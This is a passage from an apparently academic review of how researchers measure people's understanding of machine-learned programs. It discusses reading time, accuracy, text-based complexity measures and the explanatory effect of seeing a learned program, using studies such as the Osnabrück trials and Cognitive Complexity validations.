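Because students who saw p1 had to name two predicates, Schmid and colleagues analysed the versions with and without it separately, which gave eight comparisons between correct and wrong names. Only one was significant, for grandfather without p1 (p = 0.007), where a wrong name took about 36% longer if the researchers used natural logarithms. Grandparent with p1 came close to significance (p = 0.084), with a wrong name taking about 22% longer. Eight comparisons would normally require a stricter threshold, and multiplying the smallest p-value by eight gives 0.056. The averages lean in the predicted direction, but naming time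 is poor evidence of whether a particular student found the right name.

The ancestor result is a bigger problem for H4 than a non-significant result would be. In the version with p1, students who gave no name differed significantly in time from those who gave the correct one (p = 0.039). The sign of the estimate implies that they were faster, by nearly 40% under the same assumption about logarithms. This figure is based on at most seven students, so it could be a fluke. But it makes sense that people who have no idea what a recursive program means would leave the box empty and move on.

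One suggestion is that a learning system could offer examples to users who are slow to name a predicate. Such a system would have missed the people who gave up on ancestor quickly, who averaged fewer than three marks out of seven.

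## When does time spent on a program mislead about understanding?

The correlation of −0.38 between time and score in the Osnabrück trial is too weak to judge an individual student by, because it leaves about 86% of the variation in scores unexplained. If time and score both follow a bell curve, students who take one standard deviation longer than the mean should score 0.38 standard deviations below the mean on average, but about a third of them would still score above the mean. Among students who take two standard deviations longer, about one in five would. Knowing a student's time reduces the typical error in a guess at their score by less than 8%.

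Averaging over many readers cancels much of this individual variation, so average time could be a good measure of how hard a program is to understand, even if one person's time is a poor measure of how well they understand it. But the Osnabrück correlation can't establish that, since it could arise from harder programs taking longer or from slower readers understanding less.

### Slow programs and slow readers

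In this invented example, three people read the same three programs and answer seven questions about each. Each cell shows the time in seconds, then the score.

| Reader | Easy program | Medium program | Hard program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eli | 40 s, 5 | 90 s, 4 | 140 s, 3 |
| Fay | 60 s, 6 | 110 s, 5 | 160 s, 4 |
| Gus | 80 s, 7 | 130 s, 6 | 180 s, 5 |
| Average | 60 s, 6 | 110 s, 5 | 160 s, 4 |

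Everyone takes longer on the harder programs and scores lower on them, so the programs' average times and average scores have a perfect negative correlation. Within each program, however, slower readers score higher, and the correlation is perfectly positive. The correlation across all nine results is −0.39, almost the same as in Osnabrück. An instructor who concluded from this that slow readers understand less would pick Gus for extra help, although he has the highest score on every program. Ranking the programs by average time would still put them in the correct order of difficulty.

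The reverse is also possible. The results for ancestor suggest that the negative correlation in Osnabrück comes from differences between students, not between programs.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, found a reversal of this kind in real data. They asked 50 computer science students to predict the output of short Python and JavaScript functions. The researchers had obfuscated most of the functions, making them harder to read without changing what they did, for instance by giving variables meaningless or misleading names. Across all 600 answers, correct answers took longer than wrong ones (a median of 143 seconds compared with 127), but within most levels of obfuscation, correct answers were faster.

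The mix of languages may explain much of this. Students generally took longer on the Python functions but got 46% of them right, compared with 27% for JavaScript. Python therefore accounted for 63% of the correct answers but only 43% of the wrong ones, which raised the typical time of a correct answer. A researcher who assumed that slower code is harder would have wrongly ranked the Python functions as harder.

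Researchers can separate the two patterns by calculating one correlation across the readers of each program and another across the programs' averages. The second calculation needs many programs.

### What else affects the time

People who spend little time on a program may be skilled, which raises their scores, or may have given up, which lowers them. People who spend a long time may be careful and score higher, or confused and score lower. In the trial by Nguyen and colleagues, wrong answers were concentrated in the first 50 seconds, which is probably too little time to trace most of the functions. Most of the answers that took longest, up to 20 minutes on one question, were also wrong.

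People also read at different speeds. *Hierarchical Resource Rationality Explains Human Reading Behavior* (2026) reports an average of 192 words a minute among people who had 30 seconds to read an English text, with a standard deviation of 56. A reader one standard deviation above the average reads almost twice as fast as one a standard deviation below it. These differences largely cancel out when the same people read every program, but they remain in any comparison between individuals.

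People's motivation to finish quickly depends partly on what an experiment rewards. *Providing Information About Implemented Algorithms Improves Program Comprehension* (2025) tested whether labels identifying the algorithms in code help people understand it. It notes that participants may have deliberately used all the available time to gain more points. Some participants reported that the labels helped them understand the code more quickly, but if people understand sooner and then spend the rest of the time checking, their recorded times will not be shorter.

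Practice makes people faster without necessarily improving their understanding. In *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies*, 44 students sped up as they worked through eight pieces of Java code, but their accuracy did not change significantly. Each student received the code in a different random order, so practice did not favour any particular piece, unlike in the Osnabrück study.

The same trial complicates the objection that the Osnabrück times combined time spent studying with time spent answering. Five professional software engineers ranked the eight pieces by difficulty and revised their rankings over three rounds after seeing one another's reasons. The researchers then compared the final ranking with rankings based on the students' average times. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of items and 0 if they agree on as many pairs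 as they disagree on.

The time students spent reading before any question appeared correlated only 0.50 with the experts' ranking, while the time they took to predict the code's output correlated 0.86. If there are no ties, these figures mean agreement on 21 and 26 of the 28 pairs, respectively. The code stayed on the screen during the questions, so students could skim it at first and work it out only when they had to. Pure reading time is closer to the definition of inspection time, but when readers can look back at the program, they may do much of the work of understanding it after the reading time has been recorded.

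The result is based on eight short pieces of code, with difficulty judged by experts rather than measured by the students' scores. It also depends on averaging the students' times, since the correlations were lower and varied more when the researchers used individual students' times.

### Speed and accuracy

Readers can also choose how fast to work. People tend to make more mistakes when they hurry, a pattern called the speed-accuracy trade-off.

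The eight-rule version of great-grandparent shows how a reader's time and accuracy can change while her understanding of the program stays the same. Suppose she needs ten seconds to check one rule against a pair of people, and each true pair fits one of the eight rules. If she stops after four rules and answers "false" if none fits, she needs at most 40 seconds but will miss about half of the true pairs. If she is willing to check all eight, she may need 80 seconds but will miss none.

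The same problem affects comparisons between people. *The Quality of Response Time Data Inference* gives the example of two men who have to decide whether strings of letters are words. The 22-year-old is much quicker but slightly less accurate than the 73-year-old. A researcher can't tell from their average speed and accuracy whether the younger man is better at the task, or the older man is more cautious or slower at pressing buttons.

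Muggleton and colleagues wrote that the Osnabrück trial had no speed-accuracy trade-off, because low scores were not associated with short times. This is evidence that the fast students were not generally careless, but it doesn't show that hurrying would have been harmless. The best students can be faster and more accurate than the others and still make more mistakes when rushed than when they have enough time. To test whether hurrying lowers accuracy, researchers would have to vary how much time people have.

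*Hierarchical Resource Rationality Explains Human Reading Behavior* gave 39 participants 30, 60 or 90 seconds to read an ordinary text. With 30 seconds, they read 192 words a minute and skipped 39% of the words, compared with 166 words a minute and 31% when they had 90 seconds. The paper cites earlier studies in which comprehension also fell under time pressure.

The trade-off also means a clearer program may improve only one of the two measures. Readers can use the clarity to finish sooner, make fewer mistakes, or both. If they all use it only to finish sooner, their scores won't change, and a researcher who looks only at scores will miss the improvement.

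### Trials that measured both

Something like this may have happened in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), the most detailed trial of how changes to a set of rules affect readers. Lage, Chen and colleagues wrote rule sets by hand in the style of those that learning systems produce. The rules recommended foods or medicines for imaginary aliens, so participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Participants were recruited online and could see the rules while they worked out what the system would recommend, checked a given recommendation, or decided whether changing one fact would make a difference.

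The table shows the estimated increase in response time for each change to the rules.

| Change to the rule set | Recipes | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 s | 1.2 s |
| One more term in each output | 1.6 s | 2.4 s |
| One more defined concept | 5.9 s | 6.0 s |
| Naming the concepts separately instead of writing them out within the rules | 7.9 s | 13.0 s |
| One more repetition of the input conditions | 0.9 s | 1.9 s |

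Adding concepts slowed people far more than adding lines did. Adding concepts and naming them each had a statistically significant effect in both versions, while repetition had no significant effect in either. The evidence on length is harder to interpret, because the paper's text describes the effect as significant only for recipes, but its table shows smaller p-values for medicines.

The drawback of naming concepts is relevant to predicate invention because p1 also replaces written-out conditions with a name that readers have to look up. But each named concept appeared only twice in these rules, so naming it saved little text. The result doesn't rule out a benefit when a helper predicate shortens a program as much as p1 shortens great-grandparent.

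None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told participants to be accurate first and fast second, so any effect appeared in response times instead. If so, the extra seconds measure the effort people needed to reach the same accuracy, not a loss of understanding.

The accuracy result is less conclusive, though, for two reasons. First, the researchers recruited 900 people but analysed only 367, mainly because the others had failed the practice questions. This removed many people who were not trying, but also some who might have failed on the harder rule sets. Second, the estimates are imprecise. A rough confidence interval for the effect of going from one concept to five, calculated from the reported p-value for medicines, ranges from a drop of about nine percentage points (from 80% to 71%) to a slight rise.

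*Optimal presentation of decision explanations* reports a similar result for 22 clinicians who used an AI system to diagnose lung disease. The format of the explanations was associated with how long the clinicians took but had no significant effect on diagnostic accuracy. With so few participants, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect on accuracy.

When accuracy differs between programs, time may not rank them in the same order. *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017) tested 70 undergraduates on rules that several learning methods had produced from credit card data. Students were fastest and most accurate with the rules from the same two methods. But the rules from a third method, SBRL, came next in speed and last in accuracy, so a designer who judged by time alone would have preferred SBRL to two methods whose rules students applied more accurately. Each student applied a model to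 only two cases, however, so the differences in accuracy may not be reliable.

Time and accuracy agreed better in a larger trial. Keller, Czienskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping*, taught 186 people to classify vehicles approaching a military checkpoint. Each person used one of three models, each of which gave the same answer as the others in every case. One was a short decision tree that could finish after one or two questions. The others were a complete tree, which always asked three questions, and a table of risks.

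After each decision, participants could view feedback for up to 15 seconds. People with the short tree viewed the feedback for a median of 136 seconds in total, compared with 198 for the complete tree and 227 for the table. People with the short tree also made the fewest errors (10.1% on average, compared with 12.6% for the complete tree and 13.1% for the table) and did best on a surprise memory test (98%, compared with 91% and 82%). The difference in errors between the complete tree and the table was not significant.

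Keller and colleagues removed 36 people from the analysis of viewing times because they never cut the feedback short. These people apparently didn't realise that they could, so their times would have reflected a misunderstanding of a button. The researchers could spot them because viewing time was capped at 15 seconds. In a self-paced trial, it is much harder to tell who is thinking and who has been distracted.

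### Combining time and accuracy

Neither time nor accuracy is enough on its own, so researchers often combine them in a single number. Dror Feitelson describes several ways to do this in *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension*. The most common is to count time only for correct answers, as Lage and colleagues did. This removes people who guess wrongly in a few seconds, but it also removes the people who found the program hardest.

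The average time for correct answers can make a harder program look easier. Suppose ten people read program A and then program B. All ten answer the question about A correctly, five in 40 seconds and five in 80, for an average of 60. On B, the five fast readers answer correctly in 50 seconds, while the five slow ones take 120 seconds and get it wrong. Everyone takes longer on B and half of them fail, but the average time for correct answers falls to 50 seconds because it no longer includes the slow readers.

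This distortion is small when accuracy is similar for every program, so it probably had little effect on Lage and colleagues' comparisons between rule sets. It could have had more effect on their comparison between types of question, because accuracy was clearly lower when people had to decide whether a changed fact would make a difference.

Another measure is the rate of correct answers, which is the number correct divided by the time taken. Wrong answers lower the rate, so nobody has to be left out. But the rate rewards fast guessing. In the earlier seven-question example, Ana answered all seven questions correctly in 150 seconds, including her study time, while Cleo ticked "true" for every question and got six right in 35 seconds. Ana's rate is 2.8 correct answers a minute and Cleo's is 10.3. The rate is also the same for someone who gets half the answers right in one minute and someone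 who gets all of them right in two. That difference matters a great deal if the reader's job is to find errors in a program.

A related formula uses the time a person saved as a fraction of the slowest participant's time. Feitelson points out that one extreme value can distort everyone else's result. If the slowest person takes three minutes, people who finish in one and two minutes have saved about 67% and 33%. If one participant leaves to answer the phone and finishes after 20 minutes, those savings become 95% and 90%, and the difference between them almost disappears.

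A cruder scheme avoids this by using time only to separate people who answered correctly. It sorts answers into three levels: wrong, correct but slower than the median, and correct and faster than the median. But it treats all wrong answers alike, so someone who gave up after ten seconds gets the same result as someone who nearly worked out the answer in five minutes. The levels also can't be compared between trials, because the median depends on the group.

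The most careful option may be to treat the time spent on a wrong answer as a lower limit. If someone answered wrongly after 90 seconds, we assume that a correct answer would have taken them longer than that. Medical researchers do much the same with the survival times of patients who are still alive at the end of a study. This method keeps the slow failures that were left out in the example with programs A and B. But we also have to assume that more time would have led to the right answer, which is doubtful for a reader like Ben, who had already decided that p meant "grandfather" and had no reason to continue.

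Misleading programs are a problem for every measure that combines time and accuracy. Feitelson cites a study by Ajami and colleagues in which loops that counted down took people a little longer to understand, while loops with an unusual start or end caused more errors. The suggested explanation is that time reflects difficulty and errors reflect surprise. Nguyen and colleagues similarly found that misleading variable names were the only kind of obfuscation for which correct answers were consistently slower than wrong ones, perhaps because quick readers trusted the names. A misleading name in a machine-learned program could produce fast, confident and wrong answers, and a combined score would rate the program as easier to understand because of the speed. Reporting time and accuracy separately avoids this and takes very little extra work.

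### Where time is a defensible measure

Time works best as a measure of understanding when it is used to compare programs, accuracy is high for all of them, and the times are averaged over many readers who see the programs in random order. The Imperial College pilot would have been suitable for comparing times because most students got full marks.

Average time also helps a system choose between learned models, provided the system checks accuracy too. *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (2018) scores a model by how quickly people can predict its output. The score is a fixed maximum time minus the average time, whether or not the predictions are right, so a model that people apply quickly but wrongly would score well. Requiring a minimum level of accuracy before comparing times would prevent this.

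Time is much harder to defend as a test of one person's understanding, since even in Osnabrück many slow students must have understood the programs well. An organisation that wants to know whether an employee understands a program well enough to approve it should ask the employee questions about new cases.

Muggleton and colleagues propose, more reasonably, that a system offer examples when a reader is slow to name a predicate. A reader who doesn't need the examples can ignore them, so a mistake does little harm. If naming time were as closely related to understanding as overall time was to scores in Osnabrück, a system that helped the slowest quarter of readers would reach about 42% of the weakest quarter, compared with 25% if it chose readers at random.

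The system would still miss more than half of the readers who most needed help. To reach some of those who give up quickly, it could also offer examples after unusually fast responses, or ask every reader about one new case. Comparing each reader's time with their own usual pace would keep it from repeatedly interrupting people who simply read slowly.

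## Can the text of a program predict how well people will understand it?

Test scores, reading times and names all depend on people reading the program. A computer can measure the text alone in a fraction of a second. If some property of the text predicted understanding, a learning system could compare thousands of candidate programs and output the clearest one without testing them on people.

A program's length is the obvious predictor to try. Muggleton and colleagues mention early research on expert systems, which apply rules obtained from human specialists. Researchers in that field assumed that people understand smaller structures more easily. They also thought that combinations of familiar concepts were easier to follow, which is a separate claim because a short program can use unfamiliar concepts.

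### Counting the symbols in a logic program

Schmid and colleagues measured length by textual complexity, Sz, which is the number of symbols in a program. The family programs have no function symbols, which build structured objects such as lists, so Sz includes only their predicates and variables. The count for grandparent with the invented predicate p1 is as follows.

```
p(X,Y) :- p1(X,Z), p1(Z,Y).    % 3 predicates + 6 variables = 9
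p1(X,Y) :- father(X,Y).        % 2 predicates + 4 variables = 6
p1(X,Y) :- mother(X,Y).        % 2 predicates + 4 variables = 6
```

The total is 21. Without p1, the program has four rules of nine symbols each, so Sz is 36. The table gives both counts for all four programs in the Osnabrück trial. The mean scores combine the published scores of the students who named each program correctly, wrongly or not at all.

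| Program | Sz without p1 | Sz with p1 | Mean score out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 18 | 21 | 5.7 |
| Grandparent | 36 | 21 | 5.9 |
| Great-grandparent | 96 | 24 | 6.2 |
| Ancestor | 30 | 27 | 4.2 |

Great-grandparent has by far the longest version of any program, yet it had the highest mean score. Ancestor had the lowest, although both of its versions are short.

About half of the students read each version of great-grandparent. Even if everyone with the 24-symbol version had scored 7, those with the 96-symbol version must have averaged at least about 5.5 for the overall mean to reach 6.2, assuming the two groups were the same size. Students therefore did better on 96 symbols of great-grandparent than on about 30 symbols of ancestor. If comprehension were inversely proportional to size, as H3 originally stated, their scores on the long version should have been less than a third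 of their scores on ancestor.

The fixed order of the programs, with ancestor last, probably accounts for some of the gap. Comparing the two versions of great-grandparent is a fairer test of length, but it gave only weak evidence that the shorter version helped.

Sz might also fail because it doesn't account for repetition. The eight long rules for great-grandparent each describe three parent links in a row, and differ only in which links are fathers and which are mothers. Someone who notices this pattern after two or three rules can skim the others, but Sz counts the eighth rule in full although it adds almost nothing new.

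Ancestor has the opposite problem. Schmid and colleagues describe it as having low textual but high cognitive complexity, because it is recursive. The successful path from Jake to Sam uses a nine-symbol rule twice and a six-symbol rule once, for a total of 24 symbols. For an ancestor ten generations back, the total would be 87, but the program would still contain only 30 symbols. The reader may also try a path through Jake's daughter Alice, which fails, before trying his son John.

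Sz also doesn't depend on what the names mean. Replacing "father" and "mother" with q1 and q2 leaves every count in the table unchanged, but students scored lower on average on all four programs when the names were private.

### Trees, tables and rules

The length of a program doesn't determine how much work one case takes. For example, two decision trees can each have 63 yes-or-no tests, but a balanced tree classifies any case after six of them, while a tree that arranges them in a single chain needs all 63 for some cases.

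Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, asked 69 people questions about trees that differed in their number of leaves, depth and branching. Difficulty depended most on how deep into the tree a person had to go to answer. This depth varies with the question as well as the tree, so no count of the tree's parts can fully capture it. A designer could estimate this depth better by averaging the path lengths, weighted by the share of cases that follow each path. If 90% of cases finish after one test and the others need six, the average is 1.5 tests, however large the tree is.

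In the checkpoint trial by Keller and colleagues, the error rate was lower with the short tree, which fits this explanation. But that tree had both less text and shorter paths, so the trial can't separate their effects.

Comparing sizes is even harder when the formats differ. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule Based Predictive Models*, compared decision tables, decision trees and two kinds of rules. People were fastest, most accurate and most confident with the tables. In the checkpoint trial, people did worst with a table, but it was a table of risks, not a decision table. These results don't show how to compare sizes across formats, such as how many table cells are as hard to read as one branch of a tree.

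Even within one format, some symbols take more effort than others. A count that treats all symbols alike would not reflect the difference that Lage and colleagues found between extra lines and extra concepts.

Fürnkranz and colleagues asked whether people find shorter rules more plausible. In about 3,000 judgements from online workers, they found no strong preference for short rules and a weak preference for longer ones in some subject areas. One possible reason is that an extra condition can make a rule sound like a better explanation, even though it can't make the rule apply to more cases. A plausible rule isn't necessarily one that people can apply correctly, so the finding doesn't show that longer rules are easier to understand. But a system that always outputs the shortest rule may not give people the one they find most convincing.

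### Testing 121 measures on Java code

Software engineers have tried many more measures than researchers in inductive logic programming have. In *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (2019), Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues tested 121. Most were properties of the code, such as its number of lines, the length of its names or the depth of its indentation. Eleven described documentation, and five described the developer's experience or the popularity of the software components in the code.

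The researchers chose 50 methods, each roughly 30 to 70 lines long, from ten Java programs. A method is a named block of code that performs a task. The 63 participants, about 60% of them bachelor's students, each received up to eight methods and could look things up on the web. After reading a method, they clicked a button to say whether they had understood it. If they said yes, the code disappeared and they answered three questions, for example about what an abbreviation meant or what a call to another method did. The trial produced 444 evaluations, about nine per method.

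This is close to the closed-book test in the definition of comprehensibility, though the questions asked for explanations instead of answers about new cases.

The researchers removed measures that largely duplicated others, then used Kendall's rank correlation to compare the remaining 73 with several outcomes, including people's answers, their reading times and whether they thought they had understood. No correlation was stronger than 0.16 in either direction, and for 51 of the 73 measures, every correlation was weaker than 0.1. One of the two strongest was the opposite of what would be expected, because people understood methods with more coherent text slightly less well.

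Some of the weak correlations may be due to chance. In an earlier analysis with 324 evaluations, ten measures correlated slightly with reading time, but with 444 evaluations only one did.

Scalabrino and colleagues illustrate what such measures miss with four lines of code that fetch a cookie for a web address and add it to a request. The lines are short and the names are clear, so a developer would probably rate the code as readable. But someone who doesn't know the library can't tell from these lines whether the command that fetches the cookie might return nothing or cause an error.

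The choice of methods may also have hidden an effect of length. The researchers excluded very short and very long methods to avoid code that was trivial or too complex. A trial comparing five-line methods with 500-line methods would presumably find a much stronger relationship between length and understanding, but it would be less useful to someone choosing between programs of similar length.

### Combining the measures

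In 2018, Trockman and colleagues replied to the earlier analysis by reanalysing its data. They argued that understanding might depend on several properties together, even if no single property predicted it. They used LASSO regression, which drops a measure unless it improves the prediction enough to justify keeping it. Some measures of the code and its documentation had small but statistically significant relationships with understanding, and a combined model did somewhat better than chance at distinguishing code that people had understood from code they had not.

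Scalabrino and colleagues then tested combinations on their larger dataset. One model predicted whether a person would answer at least two of the three questions correctly. Given a randomly chosen success and failure, it rated the success as more likely about 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Even the most accurate model misclassified a third of the evaluations. Predictions of reading time were worse, with a correlation of at most 0.18 between predicted and actual times.

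Trockman and colleagues were right that combining measures helps, but the improvement is too small for a company to rely on the predictions. The figures may also be too favourable. To test a model, the researchers held out one evaluation and trained the model on the others, so the training data usually included several other people's results for the same method. A model could learn how hard that method was without learning what makes methods hard in general. It would probably do worse on a program that nobody has read yet, where a text measure would be most useful.

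### Differences between readers

Text measures have the same value for everyone who reads a program, so they can't explain why one person understands it and another doesn't. In the data from Scalabrino and colleagues, scores varied at least as much between people who read the same method (average variance 0.13) as between methods read by the same person (0.12).

Variation between readers limits how strongly any measure of a method's difficulty can correlate with individual scores. If differences between methods account for 10% of the variation in those scores, a perfect measure would have a correlation of only 0.32 with them, which is the square root of 0.1. The same measure would have a correlation of about 0.71 with the average scores of nine readers per method, because averaging cancels out much of the variation between readers.

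If the data follow bell curves, the strongest rank correlation that Scalabrino and colleagues found would be about 0.25 on this scale. The result is weaker evidence against text measures than it first appears, but it is still good evidence against using them to predict whether a particular person will understand a particular program.

*A Replicated Study on Factors Affecting Software Understandability*, by Kapitsaki, Lavazza and colleagues, attributes a failed replication to such differences. In the original 2023 study, three master's students with similar skills fixed bugs in 28 Java methods. Models based on the methods' text predicted how long each repair would take, mostly with an average error of 27% to 32% of the mean time.

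In April 2024, seven bachelor's students in Cyprus tried to repair the same methods, and their repair times showed no correlation with any of the text measures. The errors of the two best models rose to 42% and 48%, even though the models covered only successful repairs. The students' results varied widely. One method took one student seven minutes and another student 20. On another method, one student succeeded and three failed.

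Kapitsaki and colleagues conclude that developers' skills affect understanding much more than the characteristics of the code do. This is plausible, and they found a similar spread between readers when they replotted the data from Scalabrino and colleagues. But neither bug-fixing study is large enough to settle the question. Seven students each attempted eight methods, for a total of 56 attempts and an average of two per method, and some attempts failed. With so few readers, the researchers could easily have missed a real effect of the code. The original study had only three students, which is too few to establish that the effect it reported was real.

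### Cognitive Complexity

Most of the measures that Scalabrino and colleagues tested were designed for other purposes. The software company SonarSource introduced Cognitive Complexity in 2017 specifically to measure how hard code is to understand. SonarSource's widely used code-checking tools report it by default.

The count starts at zero and rises by one for each structure that interrupts the line-by-line flow of the program, such as a loop, a condition or a method that calls itself. A structure inside another adds a further point for each level of nesting. Shorthand that condenses several statements into one adds nothing.

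Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner (2020), in *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code Understandability*, illustrate the rules with a Java method that picks out the prime numbers in a list. In Python, it would look like this:

```
def keep_primes(numbers):
    primes = []
    for n in numbers:          # +1 for the loop
        if is_prime(n):        # +1 for the condition, +1 for nesting
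            primes.append(n)
    return primes
```

Cognitive Complexity gives the primes example a total of 3. The other example is a slot machine that draws a random number and then chooses between three outcomes. The whole choice counts as one structure, so the total is 1, and it would still be 1 with twenty outcomes. Cyclomatic complexity, an older measure based on the number of separate paths through the code, ranks the examples in the opposite order, with 2 for the primes and 3 for the slot machine. Cognitive Complexity seems closer to a reader's experience here, because someone reading the inner condition in the primes example has to remember that it is inside a loop, but can read the slot machine's outcomes one at a time.

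The extra point for methods that call themselves would also help with a program like ancestor, whose recursion Sz does not count. But one point may be too little, since a simple condition adds at least as much.

In SonarSource's own evaluation, developers in 22 open-source projects fixed the code in 77% of the cases where the tool had flagged it as too complex. This indicates that they accepted the warnings, but they may have wanted only to clear them, and nobody tested whether the new code was easier to understand.

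Muñoz Barón and colleagues instead collected data from ten earlier studies, covering 427 pieces of code and about 24,000 human evaluations. For each piece of code, they averaged the readers' results, and they correlated these averages with Cognitive Complexity. They then pooled the correlations from the studies.

| Outcome | Studies | Pooled correlation | Range across studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 9 | 0.54 | −0.03 to 0.94 |
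| Correct answers | 6 | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.57 |
| Readers' ratings of how easy the code was | 4 | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.04 |
| Time and correctness combined | 6 | 0.40 | −0.10 to 0.68 |

If the complexity measure worked perfectly, people would take longer to understand code with higher scores, answer fewer questions about it correctly and rate it lower. The measure correlates with all three in the expected direction, but only the correlation with time is strong. In at least one study, people gave more correct answers about the code with higher complexity.

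Muñoz Barón and colleagues suggest that readers spent more time on difficult code to make sure they got the answers right. Lage and colleagues explained their own results in a similar way, but they had told people to put accuracy first. The ten studies used different instructions and tasks, so it is less clear that their readers all did the same. If they did, Cognitive Complexity is useful for predicting how much effort people need, but much less useful for predicting whether they will understand the code in the end.

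Length may explain part of the correlation between Cognitive Complexity and the time people take to understand code. Longer code takes longer to read and has more room for loops and conditions. The pooled correlations are not adjusted for length, so they can't show how much better Cognitive Complexity is than a line count. A direct test would compare pieces of code of equal length but different complexity.

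The combined outcome has a further weakness. Its formula is

(time / longest time) × (1 − correctness / highest correctness),

with higher values for code that is harder to understand. The longest time and the highest correctness are the highest values for any piece of code in the same study. A piece of code with the highest correctness therefore gets zero, however long people needed. If everyone answered correctly about two pieces of code, but one took 30 seconds and the other ten minutes, the formula would rate them as equally easy. The separate correlations are more informative.

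Like Sz, Cognitive Complexity doesn't change when a programmer renames variables. They could therefore make clear code misleading by using names like those in the trial by Nguyen and colleagues, and its Cognitive Complexity would stay the same.

The measure is still reasonable for deciding which parts of a large program people should check first. If they check a part that turns out to be clear, they lose a few minutes. Using the measure to certify that a program is understandable would be much riskier, because a low value is weak evidence that readers will answer questions about the program correctly.

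### Scoring policies without readers

Some researchers use text measures instead of human trials. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. The result is a policy, which selects an action for each situation. A policy for a simulated lunar lander, for example, determines when to fire the engines.

In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) produced about 40,000 policies by training simpler models, including decision trees, linear formulas and much smaller neural networks, to imitate neural networks. Having ten people spend five minutes each on every policy would have taken more than 33,000 hours in total, so it makes sense to want an automatic measure.

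The researchers chose two measures to reflect Zachary Lipton's notion of simulatability, which concerns how well a person can work through a model's calculations. They used the time a computer takes to make one decision to estimate how hard it is for a person to reproduce that decision, and the policy's size in bytes to estimate how hard the whole policy is to read.

Before measuring a policy, the researchers rewrote it in plain Python with every step written out, which they call unfolding. A linear policy for driving a car up a hill might originally be a single call to a `predict` function. Unfolded, it has three lines that multiply the car's position and speed by fixed weights, followed by comparisons that pick the action with the highest total. Without unfolding, policies of the same type had similar measurements even when one had many more parameters than another.

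The two measures ranked the policies' interpretability differently. Trees did better than neural networks on time, but networks could do better than trees on size when both had a similar number of parameters. As in the example with 63 tests, this is because each decision follows a single path through a tree, while a network uses all its weights every time.

Kohler and colleagues had nobody read the policies, but they argue that their results agree with earlier conclusions about interpretability. User studies have found trees easier to understand than models with mathematical equations, and trees also do better on the time measure. Lipton has argued that a compact network can be easier to take in than a very deep tree, and networks can do better on the size measure. This is a weak test because, with one measure to match each view, almost any ranking of trees and networks would have agreed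 with something in the literature.

Computer time may not track human effort. A computer multiplies 22.592 by 0.03 almost as easily as it checks which of two numbers is larger, but most people find the comparison trivial and the multiplication tedious. Computer time may therefore understate how hard linear formulas and networks are for people, relative to trees.

Size in bytes favours short names over meaningful ones. In the version of grandparent without p1, replacing "father" and "mother" with q1 and q2 would save 32 bytes and make the program look more interpretable, although students scored lower with private names. This doesn't affect comparisons between policies that all use the same neutral names for their inputs, but it would matter for programs with meaningful names.

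A more basic problem is that unfolding removes a machine-learned program's invented predicates, so the measurement would miss any help they give readers. Writing out every step of great-grandparent, for example, would replace p1 with its definition and turn the 24-symbol program back into the 96-symbol one. Recursive programs such as ancestor have no fixed unfolded length, because the number of steps depends on the case. Kohler and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty with loops whose length depends on the situation.

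A fairly small human trial could show whether either measure is worth using. Researchers could pick twenty pairs of policies in which the faster policy is also the larger one, and ask people to predict each policy's action in new situations. If people predicted the faster policy more accurately in most pairs, that would be some reason to use computer time as the measure for the thousands of policies that nobody will read.

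## Does seeing the learned program make people better at the task?

Comprehension scores, reading times and text measures all rate how easily people can read a program. Donald Michie's ultra-strong criterion also requires that people who see the program do better at the task than people who have only studied the training data. King notes that this makes explanation an empirical question, and argues that AI systems for scientific research should aim to meet the criterion.

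A comprehension score can't show whether seeing a program makes people better at the task, because it doesn't account for how well they would do without the program. Suppose readers of program A classify 90% of new cases correctly, and readers of program B only 60%. If people who study the examples alone get 88% on A's task and 25% on B's, then seeing A raises accuracy by two percentage points and seeing B raises it by 35. Someone who wants people to learn from the machine should prefer B, although A is easier to apply.

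### Subtracting what people can do alone

Ai and colleagues call this difference the explanatory effect, or E_ex for short:

E_ex = C_ex − C.

Learning system M produces a program, M(E), from a set of examples E. C_ex is the mean accuracy on new cases of people who have studied an explanation based on the program, and C is the mean accuracy of people who have studied only the examples. Both averages are for the same kind of people, H. The effect of the program is C_ex minus C, so the program is beneficial to the group if the effect is positive and harmful if it is negative.

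The second term requires a control group. Researchers could instead test the same people before and after they see the program, but practice alone may improve their second score. Random assignment to two separate groups avoids this problem. In the 2025 trial of machine-written explanations, Ai and colleagues defined the effect between separate groups and required a positive effect for ultra-strong learning.

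A test of whether readers have become better at the task should mark them down for repeating a program's mistakes, which a comprehension test would not do. Muggleton and colleagues therefore note that people can be expected to benefit only if the machine has learned effectively.

An explanatory effect depends on the control group as well as the program. Giving the control group more or better examples will probably raise its scores and shrink the effect. Effects from different tasks are also hard to compare, because the control group's score limits how large the effect can be. If people get 90% right without seeing the program, seeing it can't add more than ten percentage points.

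### The chemistry experiment

In December 2016, Muggleton and colleagues tested Michie's criterion on 43 cognitive science undergraduates at the University of Osnabrück. The students had a good background in logic and Prolog, but not in inductive logic programming. The researchers reused the family tree from their first trial, disguised as a chemistry problem. The 17 people became substances called aa, ab and so on, "father" and "mother" became the chemical reactions q1 and q2, and "grandparent" became "exothermic", a term for reactions that release energy as heat or light.

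The students saw 21 facts about which substances the reactions turned into which others. They also saw five pairs of substances labelled exothermic and five labelled not exothermic. From the same material, an ILP system called Metagol had learned four rules, the first of which is:

```
exothermic(X,Y) :- q1(X,Z), q1(Z,Y).
```

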